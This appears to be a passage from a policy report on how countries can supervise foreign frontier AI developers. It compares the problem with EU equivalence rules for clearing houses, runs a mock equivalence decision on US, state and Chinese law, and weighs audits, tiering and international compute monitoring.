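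| Oversight of critical suppliers (EU and Britain) | No objection to inspections abroad, under EU law | Answers to questions and, in the EU, a subsidiary | Publicity, then limits on customers | No supplier has openly refused so far |
| Direct duties (EU AI Act) | Nothing, unless export rules get in the way | Documents, a representative, access for testing | Fines, restriction or recall | More than 30 companies received requests; no fines yet |
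| Fines and blocks (Clearview, 4chan, ChatGPT) | Help with collecting fines, which courts refuse | A wish to stay in the market | Unpaid fines, and blocks that users can evade | OpenAI changed its product; Clearview and 4chan did not |
| Voluntary testing (Britain's AI Security Institute) | Permission, in practice | Willingness | Nothing | Early results on Claude Mythos, then an interruption |

Host countries that examined a foreign company's internal operations could do so because the company wanted access to their customers or expertise and its home government did not block them. A host country cannot count on either condition with a frontier AI developer.

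### What changes when the provider is an AI developer

ESMA could rely on the Bank of England to supervise LCH, but no American agency has that kind of standing authority over OpenAI or Anthropic. A country that granted equivalence would therefore have no American supervisor to rely on.

A host also has less power over most of an AI developer's customers than the EU has over the banks that clear in London. Those banks hold European licences, so they obey when the EU tells them to stop using a clearing house, but most chatbot users hold no such licence. A host can give orders to the banks, hospitals and ministries among a developer's customers, where a failure would probably do the most damage. To stop everyone else from using a model, it has to rely on app shops and internet providers.

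The most important difference between clearing houses and frontier AI is how harm reaches a country. Losses from a failed clearing house reach its members through their contracts, so a French bank that has left the house faces little direct risk. Refusing recognition therefore protects the host country as well as punishing the firm. With frontier AI, criminals elsewhere can use a model to harm people in a country where nobody has ever bought it. A ban on sales can therefore serve as a bargaining threat, but it gives almost no protection against a model's dangerous abilities.

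A ban does even less once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Any check that might lead to a refusal has to come before release. But open weights do let a host's testers download the model and examine it without asking the developer or its government.

Financial recognition is also too slow for AI models. ESMA can take about ten months to process an application, while Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within five months. A host would have to recognise the developer and its way of working, then check individual models much faster.

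### A mock equivalence decision

If the EU had written an equivalence clause into the AI Act, modeled on its rules for clearing houses, and the European Commission had to apply it in December 2026, the Commission would ask two questions. It would ask whether the home country's binding rules achieve the same results as the Act's duties for the strongest models, and whether an authority there effectively supervises and enforces those rules. It would also need a cooperation agreement.

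| Legal system | Binding rules with equal results | Effective supervision | Cooperation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Fails: the developers' commitments are not binding | Fails: officials test and sometimes stop models, but without a published standard | Possible, but testers cannot share what they cannot demand |
| California's SB 53 | Passes in part, for catastrophic risks | Doubtful: the state can impose fines, but nobody has to approve a safety plan | Possible but untried |
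| New York's RAISE Act | Passes in part, from January 2027 | Too early to judge | Possible but untried |
| China | Fails for models offered only abroad | Passes at home, mainly for control of content | Unlikely without Beijing's approval |

**United States federal law.** In September 2026 six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, and as a continuation of self-regulation. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December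 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company would not break the law by missing those dates.

Supervision is harder to judge, because the federal government does stop models. It switched off two of Anthropic's in June, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, says that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". That may be more power than the Commission would dare to use. But because the criteria are unpublished, a foreign authority could not compare them with its own or tell whether the US government had cleared a model because it was safe or for some other reason.

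Congress could change the result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to meeting the EU's test for clearing houses. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally, and models would have to meet official safety standards. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers (press release from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But most of the act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law on 1 January 2027, the Commission could not judge how it worked before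 the second half of 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, with independent organisations doing the checking. It could also meet the requirements for rules and supervision if the approvals followed published standards. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would probably meet the supervision requirement but not the one for rules, because the revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

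A home country's definition of danger could also exclude harms that matter to other countries. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. An AI agent that broke into a Belgian hospital group and did €200 million of damage would fall far below that threshold, though the Belgian authorities would consider it serious.

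Cooperation with foreign supervisors has had less attention. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that a draft federal bill from June directed agencies to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments, but for AI research and development rather than supervision. A host country would want the new regulator to have explicit permission to share its files abroad, and the best time to ask for this is while Congress is still writing the legislation.

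**California and New York.** SB 53, which California passed in 2025, is the strongest candidate now in force. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that, under the law's approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify their claims. Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house. The EU may not be able to demand such summaries under its AI Act.

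*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state laws and the EU's code of practice share four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore be subject to the full EU duties but not to SB 53's.

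SB 53 does worse on supervision. The penalty for a breach is at most $1 million, whereas Anthropic could face a $1.5 billion fine under the AI Act. CSIS reports that the legislature removed a requirement to hire outside evaluators before passing the bill, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used any. ARI argues that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and comply.

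New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It does not apply until 1 January 2027, so an assessor would have no enforcement to examine. But it places a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose staff already know how bank supervisors share confidential files with foreign colleagues.

American states cannot make treaties, but their agencies can still sign memorandums with foreign supervisors. California's SB 53 lets officials share incident reports only with listed bodies, all of them American. The law has an equivalence clause that lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules if they are at least as strict. A short amendment could extend that clause to reports filed with the EU, so that developers would not have to report the same accident twice.

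State law may not last either. The administration set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and the June draft would have overridden state rules on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three bills now pending would leave stronger state laws in place. A careful Commission would put an expiry date on any decision about California, as it did for London.

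China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, and the regulator can order it off the market. This is more supervision than US federal law requires. But the assessment mostly covers forbidden content, and the rules exempt services not offered to the public in mainland China. The rules could therefore fail to cover a Hangzhou lab that released model weights only to foreigners.

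A cooperation agreement with China would be limited by its 2021 Data Security Law, which forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The EU would need the Chinese government's consent for every request. China would therefore be an unsuitable partner, even though its government could probably find out more about its own developers than the American government could about American ones.

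The Commission would therefore have to refuse equivalence to American federal law and to China. It could offer California a narrower deal, like its 2016 one with the United States, in which it accepted American clearing rules if clearing houses met extra conditions. A developer's SB 53 framework could satisfy the European duty to write one, provided that the developer covered the missing risks and the Commission kept its powers to request documents and test models.

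If the Commission refuses equivalence to a clearing house's home country, the clearing house loses access to the EU market, which is why the Commission has never dared to refuse London. Under the AI Act, a developer whose home country was refused equivalence would still owe its duties directly to the Commission. Equivalence is much easier to withhold when it only relieves a developer of paperwork, and other host countries would be wise to design it that way.

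### What a host can use without an equivalent home regime

**Tiering.** The EU sorts foreign clearing houses into tiers by how much its own firms have at stake in them. A host country could similarly measure its dependence on an AI developer by counting the hospitals, banks and ministries that could not work without it. That count would miss a developer that has a dangerous model but no local customers, so the host also needs a test of capability. Meeting either test should be enough to put a developer in the stricter tier.

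Thresholds based on company size work poorly for frontier AI. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required safety frameworks and annual audits only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A start-up that earned $20 million, spent $200 million and published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations would have had to provide only a transparency report and incident reports.

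The objection to a capability test is that a host must examine a model to know which tier it belongs in. Training compute can serve as a first filter, though ARI warns that it is imperfect because later models may match today's best with less compute. A host can test published weights without the developer's permission. Closed models are harder to test when the developer does not answer, and a host could put such a developer in the stricter tier until it does.

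A host country could ask any developer that wants to supply its essential services for the same consent and legal opinion that LCH gave ESMA. Signing the consent would take little effort, and preparing the opinion would reveal legal obstacles early. The opinion would include exceptions in both the United States and China, because an American lawyer would have to mention the export rules that Washington used against Anthropic in June, and a Chinese lawyer would have to mention the Data Security Law.

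Even an opinion full of exceptions is useful, because the host learns, before its hospitals depend on the model, which records its regulator may never see. The host can then ask for a substitute, such as an account for its testers or copies of test results held locally. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes another substitute, confidential computing. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test questions, and a protected chip runs software that both have inspected. The chip releases only the results, so the host never holds the weights and the developer never sees the questions. The protection would probably not withstand every government's spies, so a developer might still refuse to use it for its most sensitive models.

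**A local subsidiary.** A host could require AI developers to have a local subsidiary, as the EU does with banks' critical suppliers. Most large American developers already have one in the EU. A subsidiary without money would not help much, so the host could also require it to hold enough to pay the largest possible fine. If the host capped fines at a tenth of annual local revenue, the subsidiary would have to hold about five weeks' worth of that revenue.

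Trade law may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The trans-Pacific trade pact and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada both restrict governments from requiring companies to have a local office to sell services across the border. Both allow exceptions, and a country could strengthen its case for one by applying the requirement only to suppliers of essential services. A small country that applied it to every AI company would risk a trade dispute.

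A country without its own testers could rely on results from Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. This is the cheapest tool, but any gaps in those bodies' access to models would also limit the country relying on them, and Washington can delay Britain's access. Results also go out of date quickly, as they did with Mythos. The country should accept a result only for the exact version tested, and should ask which safeguards were on during testing.

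**Auditors.** Auditing is attractive to the country where a developer is based because an auditor's report can go abroad without foreign officials exercising powers in that country. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using non-public material, including model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Audits would cover the whole company, including models that never go on sale.

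One proposal for auditing frontier AI developers defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information the company provides. The second gives auditors deeper access and relies less on the company's word. The proposal recommends the first level as the baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A host country that relied on audits in 2027 would be trusting the developer to a large extent, although an auditor better informed than the host would have reviewed the developer's documents.

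Critics doubt that private auditors should do this work. ARI argues that no healthy market for them exists, so government examiners should start the work and share it with accredited firms only once there are enough good ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five frontier labs to check, a government could be faster and more independent. Both arguments are strong for the United States but less useful to a host such as Canada, which cannot send examiners into a San Francisco office but could rely on an auditor whose contract grants access.

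The auditor's independence matters a great deal, since the company being audited usually pays. Brundage and colleagues want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since 2002. A host country might use such a body to press for access, as the United States did with China. For years, China refused to let the American body inspect the Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies, about 200 in all, from American exchanges. China let the inspectors work in Hong Kong in 2022, and they reported full access that December. The threat worked because the companies badly wanted American investors, and a mid-sized country has nothing comparable to withhold.

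Developers will soon be audited whatever host countries do, because Illinois has made audits compulsory and the White House accord promises them. It is still unclear who will get to read the reports. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would have published a redacted report and sent it to federal and state authorities. A host country could require developers to share the full report before selling to its public sector, and could ask them to let the auditor answer its questions directly.

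### Proposals for acting together

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, contains the most ambitious proposal. An international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify whole countries, much as the UN's aviation body audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Member states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and could withhold chips from those countries. Certification resembles a single equivalence decision made for all members, which would spare small hosts the work of making their own and make retaliation against any one of them less useful.

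The main objection is that the two countries that matter most would fail. Judging by the mock decision, an import ban would cut members off from nearly every frontier model on its first day. Supporters can cite the Financial Action Task Force, which has persuaded many governments to tighten their money-laundering laws by publishing a list of countries where they are weak. But that pressure came at first from the richest countries, which would be its targets here. Certificates with long transition periods would soften the shock, but they would also repeat the EU's experience with London, where the EU kept postponing its deadline.

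Caputo and colleagues expect less of other governments. Besides relying on credible foreign assurances, they propose extending British law to any developer whose models threaten the country with "substantial and foreseeable" harm. This would cover models that do harm without being on sale, which a law tied to the market can miss. It would give British officials a legal basis for ordering a local data centre to stop running a dangerous model, or for warning the companies that use it, but it would not force a foreign company to pay a British fine. The clause is vague enough that almost any frontier developer might fall under it, so Parliament would have to define "substantial" if it wanted companies to know whether the law applied to them.

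The weakness of their plan is that it depends on foreign authorities that can give assurances. They acknowledge that no state can create such a system alone, and two years later the American part is still voluntary.

In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief outlines what an international monitor could check. Developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and their computing provider would confirm the notice before letting them start. Computing power is a good thing to monitor because large training runs need a lot of it, data centres are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

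Rivals may not trust the monitor, and a developer could rent machines in a country that had not joined. The check on suppliers is much less useful when the developer owns its data centres, as Google does. Chips could in principle report their own activity. Optimists among the experts the board cites expect such a system within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it impossible between hostile states.

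The board would begin with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify, and add hardware later. Even a modest register would let a host know that a large new model is in training, who is training it and where, which it cannot find out today. To learn whether the model was safe, someone would still have to test it or talk to the people who built it.
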